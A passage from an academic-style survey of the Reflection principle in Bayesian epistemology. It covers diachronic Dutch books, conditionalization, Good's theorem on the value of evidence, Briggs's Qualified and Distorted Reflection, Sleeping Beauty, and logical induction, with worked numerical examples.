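Skyrms is right that foreseeing the Dutch book does not protect the agent. But his reply also shows the source of her trouble, which is that she now considers today's sale fair and tomorrow's purchase a mistake. She could remove this mismatch by raising her credence to 0.95 today, but then she would be making the same unsupported jump a day early. Skyrms makes this point about Ulysses, and agrees with Maher that rationality does not require us to do whatever it takes to be coherent.

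Other critics deny that the loss is certain. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that the three-bet scheme works only if the bookie knows the agent's later credence. If the traveller reaches 0.95 but the bookie misjudges her and doesn't offer the ticket back, then with an unsound bridge she keeps the 0.60 and wins the side bet, for a gain of 0.775. Even if she tells him her credence, he may be misled, since people make mistakes about their own credences too. Rescorla argues that an agent who fails to conditionalize faces a sure loss even without such infallible knowledge, so that one can reject this Dutch book and keep Lewis's. Although his objection removes the guarantee of a loss, the traveller still expects to lose as long as there is some chance that the bookie will offer the ticket back, because by her present credences the first two bets are fair and the repurchase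 is bad.

Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a stricter test, under which a set of bets shows incoherence only if it would lose money under any interpretation of the claims, much as a contradiction is false whatever its non-logical words mean. The Dutch book for Reflection fails this test because the loss disappears if the sentence about the agent's later credence means something else. Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. Another reply, *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, argues that Mahtani's test would give up some highly plausible requirements of coherence and still would not defeat the Dutch book for Reflection.

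### Why conditionalizing and satisfying Reflection can come apart

Van Fraassen thinks that anyone who conditionalizes automatically satisfies Reflection, so he finds it remarkable that the critics of Reflection had not already raised their objections against conditionalization. He offers Reflection as a more lenient standard for people who sometimes change their minds without conditionalizing.

Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither Conditionalization nor Reflection entails the other. Conditionalization concerns what an agent does when evidence arrives, whereas Reflection concerns what she now thinks of her later credences. The proof above assumed she was sure she would conditionalize. She can be sure of this and then fail to conditionalize, or conditionalize without having been sure she would.

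Suppose the traveller will conditionalize perfectly when the report comes tomorrow, but past embarrassments have led her to think that good news makes her overconfident. She believes that if the bridge passes, her confidence in it may well rise to 0.95 instead of 0.871. When she supposes that she will be at 0.95, she infers that the bridge has passed and so gives it 0.871. This violates Reflection, which requires 0.95.

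She may also satisfy Reflection tonight because she is sure that she will conditionalize, but then fail to do so tomorrow, lowering her credence to 0.3 after a pass. An agent who knew her own credences and was sure that she would never change them, whatever the evidence, would also satisfy Reflection.

Weisberg accepts that Reflection and conditionalization can be connected, but only with assumptions about self-knowledge that he thinks are poor. Maher makes one such connection. On his definition, an agent regards a shift in her credences as learning E and nothing else if supposing that the shift occurs affects her present credences exactly as supposing E does. If she also satisfies Reflection for that shift, her new credences must be her old ones given E, as conditionalization requires. The argument is valid, but it doesn't apply to someone who receives E as evidence without regarding the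 shift in this way.

### The interval form

Van Fraassen's later, weaker version of the principle requires only that one's present opinion about A lie within the range of opinions one may later have. The traveller's 0.6 lies between 0.158 and 0.871, so she satisfies it. She would also satisfy it with a present credence of 0.3 or 0.8 if she still foresaw the same two values. The principle also applies to people whose opinions are vague, such as someone who will say only that rain is two to three times as likely as not.

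Van Fraassen defends this version without appealing to bets. He describes a weather forecaster who gives a forecast each evening and a revised one the next morning. One evening the forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain, although the procedures in his manual will lead to a morning figure below 20 per cent whatever data come in overnight. People who must decide that evening whether to take an umbrella the next day use his forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, but 50 per cent can't be the best estimate of a figure that is certain to be below 20. Van Fraassen thinks that a forecaster who cared about his work could not be content with this.

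The defect would also show in the record of his forecasts. Suppose he announces "rain" when his probability of rain is above 2/3 and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and that on 100 days his procedures make him announce "rain" in the evening but only "some chance of rain" the next morning. If it rains on fewer than two thirds of those days, his evening announcements are wrong more than a third of the time. If it rains on more than two thirds, his morning announcements are too cautious. A good forecaster could have such a run through bad luck, but his procedures guarantee that one of these errors will occur.

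The interval form is less lenient than it looks, because van Fraassen applies it to all of an agent's estimates and not only to her credences. Consider a bet that is void unless the traveller's later credence is exactly $r$. If it is $r$, the bet pays $1-r$ if the bridge is sound and costs $r$ if it isn't. Her later self will value this bet at 0 in every case. If her credence is $r$, the bet is worth $r(1-r) - (1-r)r = 0$, and otherwise it is void. The range of her possible later estimates is therefore the single number 0, so her present estimate must also be 0. If she thinks there is some chance that her later credence will be $r$, this requires

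$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A)=r)\,(1-r) - \bigl(1 - Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A)=r)\bigr)\,r = 0$$

and the only solution is $Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A)=r) = r$, which is the original principle. The derivation assumes that her credences are precise and that her later self will know what they are. People with vague opinions, or with poor insight into their own minds, have only the interval form to satisfy.

### Why an agent should welcome learning

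Even if an agent expects her credence to stay the same on average, learning can be worthwhile because it lets her act differently depending on what she learns. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes never lowers her expected utility by gathering free evidence before she decides. L. J. Savage had a version of the result in 1954. Earlier versions appear in Frank Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, unpublished until 1990, and in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) draws attention to Hosiasson's paper.

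For the proof, start with an agent who will do the same thing whatever she learns. Evidence makes no difference to the value of her act, because her later credences average out to her present ones. "Always cross", for example, is worth −2 without the inspection. With it, crossing will look to be worth about 6.13 after a pass and −15.26 after a fail, and 0.62 × 6.13 − 0.38 × 15.26 is again −2. Now let her choose after she learns the result. She can still do what she would have done anyway, so she does at least as well as before, and she does better if some result would lead her to a better act. In symbols,

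$$\sum_i Cr_0(E_i)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E_i) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i Cr_0(E_i)\,EU(a \mid E_i) = \max_a EU(a)$$

On the left she picks the best act for each result. On the right she picks one act for all of them.

Without an inspection, the traveller's best act is to stay, which is worth 0. With one, she crosses only after a pass, which is worth 0.54 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 5.4 − 1.6 = 3.8. The inspection is therefore worth 3.8 to her, and she should accept it at any price below that. If crossing an unsound bridge were worth −200 instead of −20, crossing after a pass would contribute 5.4 − 16 = −10.6, so she would stay whatever the inspector reported. The inspection would then be worth nothing to her, though hearing the report would do her no harm.

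The theorem concerns what she can expect from the evidence and does not guarantee that the evidence will help. There is an 8 per cent chance that the bridge is unsound but will pass the inspection, which would lead her to cross it when she would otherwise have stayed at home. She already knows this, and the 1.6 in the sum accounts for it.

Good's result depends on several assumptions, which Maher spells out. Gathering the evidence must not itself make the traveller worse off, and it must leave the same acts open to her. She must be coherent and must maximize expected utility when she chooses. Her decision to gather evidence must not be a sign of anything that it doesn't cause. This last assumption would fail if she asked for an inspection only after noticing a crack in the bridge, because her asking would then be a sign of a crack that it didn't cause.

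Above all, she must expect to update well, which for Maher means satisfying Reflection for every change the evidence could produce. Suppose the drinking traveller had to decide whether to cross after her drinks. With a credence of 0.95, she would value crossing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and she would cross. By her sober credence, crossing is worth −2, so she would do better to refuse the drinks, even if they were free and otherwise harmless. Maher thinks an agent can foresee a change that violates Reflection without being at fault, but he proves that, other things being equal, she cannot expect to gain by choosing such a change over one that satisfies Reflection.

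The proof also assumes that the agent's disposition to react to the evidence does not itself affect the outcome. This assumption would fail if someone loosened the planks because they knew she would trust a pass. When all these assumptions hold, the agent has no reason to avoid evidence or to prevent herself in advance from responding to it as she would.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. For example, the evidence need not make her certain of anything. If she hears the inspector's answer through a high wind, she may become only 90 per cent sure that he said "pass". *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to such cases, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain information.

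Precise credences are harder to give up. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold in general on the plausible decision theories now available for imprecise beliefs. In Siniscalchi's urn example, the cautious player's plan before the draw is to bet on blue, which guarantees her a 2/3 chance of winning. But she knows that learning the ball isn't green would make her switch to amber, and that plan guarantees her only a 1/3 chance. By her own standards, she would be better off not hearing the news. One can take this as a reason to avoid free evidence in such cases, or as an objection to her way of choosing.

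### Huttegger's defence of Reflection

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, tries to explain what Reflection requires and under which assumptions. He does not claim that every rational person satisfies it in all circumstances. He treats an anticipated later credence as one that the agent either plans to adopt or is certain she will have. In both cases, Reflection constrains her current opinions.

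He first treats Dutch books as diagnoses. Ramsey thought a Dutch book was important because it reveals an inconsistency, in that the agent puts different prices on what are really the same bets, and not because she loses money. A diagnosis alone does not determine the treatment, and a Dutch book likewise leaves open what the agent should change, if anything. Ulysses violates Reflection because he expects the Sirens' song to distort his beliefs. The Dutch book against him correctly reveals that expected distortion, but it gives him no reason to adopt the distorted beliefs before he sails.

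This reading removes the most absurd consequence that critics drew from the Dutch book, namely that the sober traveller should raise her credence to 0.95. It also makes the principle conditional, a limitation Huttegger accepts. An agent who expects to form her later beliefs rationally should satisfy Reflection, and one who violates it cannot expect to form them rationally. Huttegger also distinguishes being rational about one's beliefs from being rational all things considered. Forgetting is a small failure of the first kind, but avoiding it may not be worthwhile.

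Making the principle conditional on learning could empty it of content. Maher proposes that regarding a change in belief as learning is the same thing as satisfying Reflection with respect to it. He argues that the cause of the change doesn't matter, since someone could learn how a coin will land even from a drug that makes her certain of the result, if she thinks a genie will make the coin land that way. But if learning is defined by Reflection, nobody can break a rule that requires satisfying Reflection whenever one learns.

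Huttegger's second argument gives the principle an independent basis in accuracy. Score a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. By the traveller's sober credence, the expected score of being at 0.95 is

$$0.6 \times (1-0.95)^2 + 0.4 \times 0.95^2 = 0.3625$$

The expected score of staying at 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Her expected score after the drinks is higher by 0.1225, which is 0.35², the square of the gap between the two credences. She therefore expects the drinks to make her beliefs less accurate. Conditionalizing on the inspection's result lowers her expected score from 0.24 to about 0.12, so she expects the inspection to make her beliefs more accurate.

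Let $Y$ be the credence in A that the agent expects to have later, whatever its value turns out to be. She can compare $Y$ with every other estimate that depends only on $Y$, such as the midpoint between $Y$ and 0.5. Of all these estimates, including $Y$, the one with the lowest expected score is $Cr_0(A \mid Y)$, her present credence in A given the value of $Y$. She satisfies Reflection if $Y$ equals this estimate. Otherwise, she could expect to be more accurate by correcting $Y$, using only the information and concepts that $Y$ supplies.

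The argument covers what Skyrms calls black-box learning, in which the agent can say what her later credence might be but not what would bring it about, as when she intends only to think a question over. The proof for conditionalization does not cover such cases, because it starts from a list of possible evidence. Huttegger shows that the argument works for a large class of scores besides squared distance. He derives this class from the condition that an agent should expect her own credence to score best. If a score lacked this property, an agent who used it could expect some other credence to score better than her own. He admits that the condition is demanding and that other considerations can outweigh it. He also leaves out cases in which the agent may learn something that she cannot now express.

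Huttegger thus gives a reason for satisfying Reflection that does not depend on which belief changes count as learning. An agent who violates Reflection expects her later beliefs to be less accurate than they could be. She can fix this only if she will be able to make the correction later. The traveller knows this morning that 0.6 will be a better estimate than 0.95, however sure she feels after the drinks, but by then she may be too drunk to apply the correction.

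## Foreseen changes that are not learning

The traveller who expects to drink foresees a belief that she should not adopt in advance. Most of the cases that critics brought against Reflection are like hers, and van Fraassen (1995) compares them to the story of Ulysses. But different things go wrong in different cases, and in at least one, nothing has to go wrong. In that case the foreseen belief may be better than the present one, and the agent should move towards it now.

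### Six cases against Reflection

Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six types, roughly following the taxonomy that Bovens (1995) gave in *P and I Will Believe that Not-P*.

Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she will take it is sure that she will have this confidence, so Reflection requires her to have it already. But taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

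William Talbott's case is about ordinary forgetting. A woman eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget tonight's meal and remember only that she has spaghetti for 10 per cent of her dinners. Her later credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.10, and under Reflection she should lower her credence to 0.10 now, even though she can see the spaghetti on her plate.

In Frank Arntzenius's case, monks escort a woman to Shangri-la, by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. Either way, she will arrive with memories of the mountains, so she will be only half sure that she came through them. If she is now on the mountain path and knows all this, Reflection implies that she should already be only half sure that she is travelling through the mountains.

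In Maher's example, a woman is 90 per cent sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that she would become certain of whatever he told her. Reflection requires her current credence in heads, conditional on her later being certain of heads, to be 1, even though she thinks Persi may be guessing.

Briggs describes Bovens's case of a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Under Reflection, the more strongly she expects to have such doubts, the less confident she should be in the hypothesis today.

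Briggs's own example is a student deciding whether to take a PhD at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. He is undecided whether God exists, but expects that studying there would raise his credence to 0.90. Under Reflection, he should now have credence 0.90 that God exists, conditional on later having that credence, as if his enrolment were evidence for God's existence.

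### Qualified Reflection

Several philosophers had proposed that one should defer to one's future self only under good conditions. Ned Hall asked for true evidence and a rational response to it, Simon Evnine for beliefs that improve over time, and Adam Elga for trust in one's future memory and judgement. Briggs turns these suggestions into a theorem. Let the $B$s be the things an agent might learn. Qualified Reflection requires her to satisfy Reflection provided that, for every $B$,

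- $Cr_0\bigl(Cr_1(A \mid B) = Cr_0(A \mid B)\bigr) = 1$, which means that she is certain she will conditionalize, at least where A is concerned;
- $Cr_0(B \mid Cr_1(B)=1) = 1$, which means that she is certain that what she updates on will be true.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her own present credences, that exactly one of the $B$s is true, and that the agent can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

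The proof is short. Suppose that her later credence in A will be $r$. Since she is certain that she will conditionalize, she can get there only by taking herself to have learned some $B$ on which her present credence in A is $r$. Since she is certain that she will update on truths, that $B$ is true. So the supposition that she will be at $r$ amounts to the supposition that one of those $B$s is true. Her credence in A is then an average over them, and every number in the average is $r$:

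$$\frac{\sum_B Cr_0(A \mid B)\,Cr_0(B)}{\sum_B Cr_0(B)} = \frac{r\sum_B Cr_0(B)}{\sum_B Cr_0(B)} = r$$

Both sums run only over the $B$s that would take her to $r$.

Someone who expects to take LSQ cannot meet both conditions. If she thinks the drug will make her more confident than her evidence warrants, she does not expect to conditionalize. If she thinks it will give her false beliefs that would support flying, she does not expect to update on truths. The spaghetti eater does not expect to conditionalize either, since nothing she is likely to learn would take her from near certainty to 0.10 by conditionalization. The woman on the mountain path also does not expect to conditionalize, because she will keep all her memories of the mountains but stop trusting them.

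### How much to discount a foreseen belief

An agent with the slightest suspicion that she will update badly gets no guidance from Qualified Reflection. Briggs therefore adds a formula for how far she should discount the later credence. Let each $W$ combine one thing she might learn with the supposition that her later credence in A will be $r$. Her expected departure from conditionalizing on true evidence is

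$$D = \sum_W \bigl(r - Cr_0(A \mid W)\bigr)\,Cr_0(W \mid Cr_1(A)=r)$$

Each term is the gap between $r$ and the credence she now thinks she should have in that situation, weighted by how likely the situation is if she ends up at $r$. Distorted Reflection is then

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A)=r) = r - D$$

Every coherent agent satisfies this equation, because the weighted average of the $Cr_0(A \mid W)$ is her credence in A given that she will be at $r$. The equation therefore cannot rule out anything that the laws of probability allow. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which is also just a consequence of those laws but lets people use probabilities they can easily judge to work out one they can't.

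Persi's friend, for example, can work out how much to trust her future certainty. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly, and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed wrongly. She should then have credence 0.95 in heads, but she will have credence 1. So $D$ is 0.05, and her current credence in heads, given that she will be certain of it, should be 0.95.

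She might instead know that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, and that she will believe him regardless. A slow report of heads has probability 0.45 and would justify certainty. A fast one has probability 0.05 and would justify only 0.5. This gives

$$D = \frac{0 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5} = 0.05$$

The discount is the same whether she expects to be slightly overconfident every time or badly overconfident one time in ten.

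She can still gain by talking to him. Maher supposes that a bookie will give her $1 for calling the coin correctly and take $2 if she is wrong. Without Persi she would decline. After talking to him she would bet on whatever he said, which Maher values at $0.70, using a 90 per cent chance that Persi is right. Briggs also counts lucky guesses, which raises the chance to 95 per cent and the value to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = $0.85. But if a wrong call cost $30, she would still bet after talking to Persi, because she would be certain of winning. By her present credences that bet is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −$0.55, so she would do better to avoid him.

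In the simplest version of the LSQ case, no evidence could justify a credence of 0.99 in being able to fly, and her future confidence has no bearing on whether she can. $D$ is then 0.99 minus her present credence, so subtracting it from 0.99 gives her present credence again, and the foreseen belief does not affect the result. The spaghetti eater's foreseen belief does not affect the result either, but there $D$ is negative, because 0.10 is far too low.

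Briggs also works out a version in which the foreseen belief may carry some weight. There is one chance in a thousand that God will descend from the clouds and announce that the woman can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99. Any other evidence would support only 0.001. The drug would make her believe she had heard the announcement whether or not there was one. If she now supposes that her credence will be 0.99, she has to consider whether the announcement or a false memory of it would be the cause. If there is one chance in ten thousand that she takes the drug, the announcement is about ten times likelier than the false memory, and her credence on that supposition should be about 0.90. If there is one chance in a hundred, the false memory is about ten times likelier, and her credence should be about 0.09.

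Some object that real people are never certain of updating well. Briggs replies that near certainty is enough, because someone who comes close to meeting the two conditions should come close to satisfying Reflection. This reply is right if she is nearly certain that she will have updated well, given the particular credence she foresees. No gap in the sum can exceed 1, so if there is only a 2 per cent chance that she reached $r$ by bad updating, $D$ is at most 0.02. But general confidence in her own judgement is not enough. The woman with one chance in a hundred of taking LSQ is 99 per cent sure that she will stay off it, yet she should discount a later credence of 0.99 almost entirely. Briggs makes a similar point about a scientific hypothesis that is hard to verify. A later credence of 0.45 in it might well come from good evidence, while later certainty would more likely come from a mistake.

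### When the foreseen belief may be better

Briggs argues that if the small-town scientist's coming doubts are well founded, she should lower her credence in her hypothesis now. She expects to conditionalize on true evidence, so Qualified Reflection applies. Briggs therefore rejects the plausible defence that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, so the scientist should stand by hers until the evidence arrives.

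Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence will rightly lower her credence in the hypothesis to 0.01. Even if she would otherwise become certain of it, her present credence can be at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208. To stay at 0.9, she would have to put the chance of dropping to 0.01 at no more than about 10 per cent, and so regard herself as a rare exception among small-town scientists. She can think that without violating Reflection, but she can't both accept the 80 per cent forecast and stay at 0.9. The failures of other scientists are evidence that she already has but has not yet applied to herself.

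The verdict changes if she expects the doubts to come from misleading evidence, because she is then in the position of Persi's friend. If she expects to believe false reports, she is like the woman who would remember an announcement that never happened. Briggs grants that a scientist may have practical reasons to believe more than her evidence supports. Confidence might help her career, or science might advance faster if scientists were overconfident in their own ideas. But these reasons for wanting the belief do not make the hypothesis more likely.

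There is no single verdict on William James University, because the story leaves open what the education would do to the student. Briggs gives three readings:

- He may think it would ruin his standards, in which case he should discount the later belief just as he would discount one produced by a drug.
- He may think it would correct a weakness, for instance by making him alert to a kind of evidence, drawn from feeling, that he has been bad at gathering. If so, he expects to conditionalize on true evidence, and his credence in God, given that he will reach 0.90, should be 0.90.
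- He may expect some of each. The university might teach him to notice real evidence but also to overvalue it a little, or he might not know whether it would do him good or harm. Either way he should discount the later belief in part, as Persi's friend does.

The favourable reading works because it treats the education as a source of new evidence. A student who thinks that he has all the evidence but weighs it badly is a harder case. Qualified Reflection compares his later credence with what he now thinks the evidence supports, so any change in how he weighs the evidence, even an improvement, counts as a failure to conditionalize. Briggs concedes a limit of this kind, which is that the account cannot cover an education that would rightly lead him to question conditionalization itself.

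Distorted Reflection is less restrictive because the credences in the formula for $D$ are conditional on the later belief as well as on the evidence. He can therefore treat the opinion of his educated self as evidence in its own right, much as he might treat a teacher's. If he trusts that opinion completely, $D$ is 0 even though he expects to stop conditionalizing by his present standards.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

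If the traveller is right to distrust the beliefs she will have tonight, it seems odd that a bookie can take money from her because she distrusts them. Briggs explains this by arguing that not every Dutch book reveals incoherence.

Someone who believes both that a bridge is sound and that it is unsound is incoherent. But someone who merely believes that she holds both beliefs might have good evidence for this, since people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Still, she must be wrong about something, either what she believes or whether the bridge is sound. Briggs calls her condition self-doubt and compares it to G. E. Moore's paradox, in which someone believes that it is raining and also that she does not believe it.

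Briggs takes from Moore a test based on what a person can coherently suppose. Nobody can coherently suppose that a bridge is both sound and unsound, but a person can coherently suppose that she believes it is both. Briggs applies the test to betting by taking the bets an agent actually makes and checking how they would pay in every possible situation, including those in which she would have had other credences and made other bets. If she would lose in all of them, she is incoherent. If she would lose only where her credences would lead her to make those bets, the Dutch book reveals only self-doubt.

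Self-doubt can lose an agent money even when she makes all her bets at once. Suppose the traveller's credences that the bridge is sound and unsound are 0.6 and 0.4, but she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she is muddled and that her two credences add up to 1.05. She accepts a bet that wins $4 if she is muddled and loses $1 if she isn't. She also agrees that, if she is muddled, she will buy a $100 ticket on each of the two propositions at the prices her credences support. If she is muddled, she pays $105 for tickets that return $100, and the $4 she wins leaves her $1 down. She also loses $1 if she isn't muddled, so this is a Dutch book. But if she is not in fact muddled, the prices she has agreed to are $60 and $40. At those prices, had she been muddled, she would have broken even on the tickets and won $4.

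The Dutch book for Reflection works in a similar way. The traveller thought she had an even chance of drinking. If she stays sober, her only bets are the conditional sale and the side bet, and she loses 0.175. Those bets would have earned her 0.775 if she had been drunk and the bridge unsound, so the loss shows only self-doubt. If she drinks, she buys the ticket back at 0.95, and her three bets together would lose in every situation, but by then she has changed her credence without evidence.

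Violating conditionalization, by contrast, counts as incoherence. Briggs assumes, as Lewis did, that the agent cannot be mistaken about her evidence, and so considers only situations in which what she has learned is true. The second traveller loses $5 in all of them. This verdict depends on the assumption. If the bridge fails the inspection, she has made only bets 1 and 2, which would have earned her $30 had it passed and been sound. A critic who included such situations in the test could say that she too is merely self-doubting until the bridge passes.

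Briggs gives another reason for the contrast, which does not depend on which situations we admit. As Maher had noted, someone who actually makes a change that violates Reflection fails to conditionalize. But someone who violates Reflection today only gives some credence to making such a change. She ought to doubt herself in this way if others may force-feed her LSQ, or if she has decided that Persi is worth hearing despite his charm, even if getting into such a situation was a mistake.

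### Expecting errors but no bias

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock defended Reflection in 1994 as a description of a mildly idealized person they called Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, and corrects himself as soon as he notices. He knows he will make more such mistakes but thinks he is as likely to err in one direction as the other. He therefore expects his later credence to be right on average, and Green and Hitchcock concluded that he satisfies Reflection.

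Briggs accepts the conclusion but doubts that it is a guide to what the rest of us should do. Many people notice biases in themselves that they suspect they can't correct. For them, copying Joe would be like copying angels who never apologize because they never do wrong. Joe satisfies Reflection because the overestimates and underestimates he expects happen to cancel out in $D$, which Briggs calls a lucky coincidence, and not because he trusts his future judgement.

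Joe's lack of bias may not be enough for him to satisfy Reflection. Suppose he is waiting at the bridge with the first traveller's credences. His credence should become 0.871 after a pass and 0.158 after a fail, but he expects to land 0.1 above or below the correct figure with equal probability. His expected later credence is still 0.6. But if he supposes that he will be at 0.971, he can infer that the bridge has passed and that he has overshot, so his credence on that supposition should be 0.871. He violates Reflection for every credence he might end up with. To satisfy it, he would need his errors to balance among all the ways of reaching each credence. If he might reach 0.7, for instance, the evidence would have to support 0.6 in half of those ways and 0.8 in the other half. Green and Hitchcock's description of Joe does not guarantee this.

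*Superconditioning* (2024) gives a related result. Suppose an agent foresees several credences that she might move to. We can represent the change as conditionalization in some larger space of possibilities if and only if her present credences are a weighted average of the later ones. The potion that sets the traveller's credence to 0.9 or 0.3 at random passes this test, because the average is 0.6, her present credence. Formally, the potion is the same as an experiment with two possible results. She can tell them apart only by asking whether her later credence depends on the condition of the bridge.

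### Forgetting and losing track of time

People can avoid drugs and persuasive friends, but everyone forgets things and loses track of time. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern studies when agents with these limits satisfy the interval form of Reflection, which requires a present credence to lie within the range of possible later credences. He describes an agent by its state at each moment, which contains all the information it has at that moment. A system is synchronous if the agent always knows what time it is. The agent has perfect recall if its present state records the series of states it has been through. Halpern proves that in a synchronous system with perfect recall, credences about the course of events change by conditionalization and the interval form holds.

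It can fail without perfect recall, as it does for someone who sees a coin land heads and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result. The woman on the mountain path will remember her journey correctly, but she also lacks perfect recall in Halpern's sense, because she would have arrived in the same state had she gone by sea, and so her state does not determine which way she came.

Losing track of time causes a different problem, which Halpern illustrates with the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. One answer is 1/2, because it was 1/2 on Sunday and she always knew that she would wake.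 Elga argued for 1/3, which is also the proportion of wakings that would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times.

If Elga is right, Beauty's credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 however the coin lands, which violates even the interval form. Halpern and Mark Tuttle developed a method that gives 1/2. Halpern shows that anyone with perfect recall who uses it will satisfy the interval form, with or without a clock, and he takes this to support the method. But a defender of 1/3 can reply that Reflection is plausible only for people who know what time it is. Betting arguments do not settle the matter, because there are Dutch books against both answers. Hitchcock's book against 1/2 repeats a bet at every waking, while Halpern's book against 1/3 uses a bet that counts only once, however often she accepts it.

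Halpern thinks the trouble comes from Sleeping Beauty's lack of a clock, not from the drug. The same question arises if she stays awake and forgets nothing, but has no sense of how much time has passed and the experiment lasts twice as long after tails.

Sleeping Beauty and the woman on the way to Shangri-la are the subjects of two of the five thought experiments that Arntzenius used against Reflection. The reply *person moments make sense of anthropics* holds that none of the five requires anyone to change her beliefs except by conditionalizing on evidence. Another of the five, which Arntzenius credits to John Collins, shows the effect of losing track of time without the dispute over 1/2 and 1/3, because the methods that give those two answers for Sleeping Beauty agree in this case.

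A prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly, but clock B is an hour ahead of clock A. He knows that one of them is right and gives each an even chance. His jailers have tossed a fair coin and will turn off the light at midnight if it landed heads. At 11:30 the light will certainly still be on. If clock A is right, the clocks will then read 11:30 and 12:30. He will think it may be 12:30, when the light would be off if the coin had landed heads, so his credence in heads will fall to 1/3. If clock B is right, the clocks will read 10:30 and 11:30, so he will know it is before midnight and his credence will stay at 1/2. His expected credence in heads at 11:30 is therefore 5/12, although his present credence is 1/2 and he will neither forget anything nor make a mistake in reasoning.

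His present credence is still only just within the range of the later ones. Halpern explains the mismatch by pointing out that the prisoner will not know when it is 11:30, so he cannot pick out the belief he is supposed to defer to. Halpern then changes the story so that clock A certainly gives the true time and the prisoner doesn't know which clock the jailers go by. Now he will know when it is 11:30. The light will be on with probability 3/4, leaving him with credence 1/3 in heads, and off with probability 1/4, making him certain of heads. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is his present credence.

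## Changes that come from thinking longer

The prisoner lacks a fact, the right time, that somebody could tell him. An agent under logical uncertainty already has the information she needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it, like the traveller who has the builder's drawings but hasn't done the sums. The traveller can foresee that doing the sums will change her credence as clearly as she can foresee that the inspector's report will. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for a change that comes from thought alone, although it seems natural to treat such a change like the one the report would cause.

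### Why a coherent agent has nothing left to work out

Suppose the traveller plans to calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi tomorrow. She has no idea what it is, so her credence that it is 7 is 0.1. After the calculation, her credence will be 1 or 0. Her expected later credence is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as her present one, so this case looks like the bridge example.

But the proof used in the bridge example assumed coherent credences, and hers are not. If the digit is 7, this is a truth of arithmetic that holds in every consistent possibility in which 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a consequence of a claim is at least as likely as the claim itself, so she would have to be as sure of the 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not 7, her credence in 7 would have to be 0. A coherent agent therefore already knows the digit and has no change in belief to foresee. Huttegger's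 accuracy argument for black-box learning doesn't help here, because it also relies on coherent credences.

According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950. One repair is to treat the ten digits as open possibilities anyway, and to make her credences respect a logical connection only once she has proved it. She could then conditionalize on each theorem as she would on a report. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what her credences should be before she has a proof. Suppose a slow program has printed 0, 1 or 2 on every input so far, though nobody can prove that it always will. Her credences in those three outputs for the next input should already add up to nearly 1, but the repair doesn't require this without a proof.

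Dutch book arguments don't provide a usable standard either, at least in their usual form. If the digit is not 7, a bookie who has calculated it can sell the traveller a ticket on 7 for $0.10. The ticket doesn't pay out in any consistent possibility, so she is certain to lose. Anyone with a credence between 0 and 1 in a mathematical claim can be exploited this way, and the only protection is to know all of mathematics. A usable standard has to ignore bookies who win only because they have calculated more than she could.

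### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* supplies such a standard. The paper describes a reasoner that assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these credences daily. Its credence in the sentence $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is also the price at which it will buy or sell a share worth $1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list.

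Traders now take the place of the bookies. Each day, a trader places orders based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. Its computing time on day $n$ can grow with $n$, but no faster than some fixed power of $n$ (polynomial time). We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent, by simple Boolean logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all these assignments, is bounded below but not above. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

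For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $4.50 at risk. From then on, each share is worth $1, and the trader gains $0.50 a day forever. A reasoner that keeps this price is therefore not a logical inductor.

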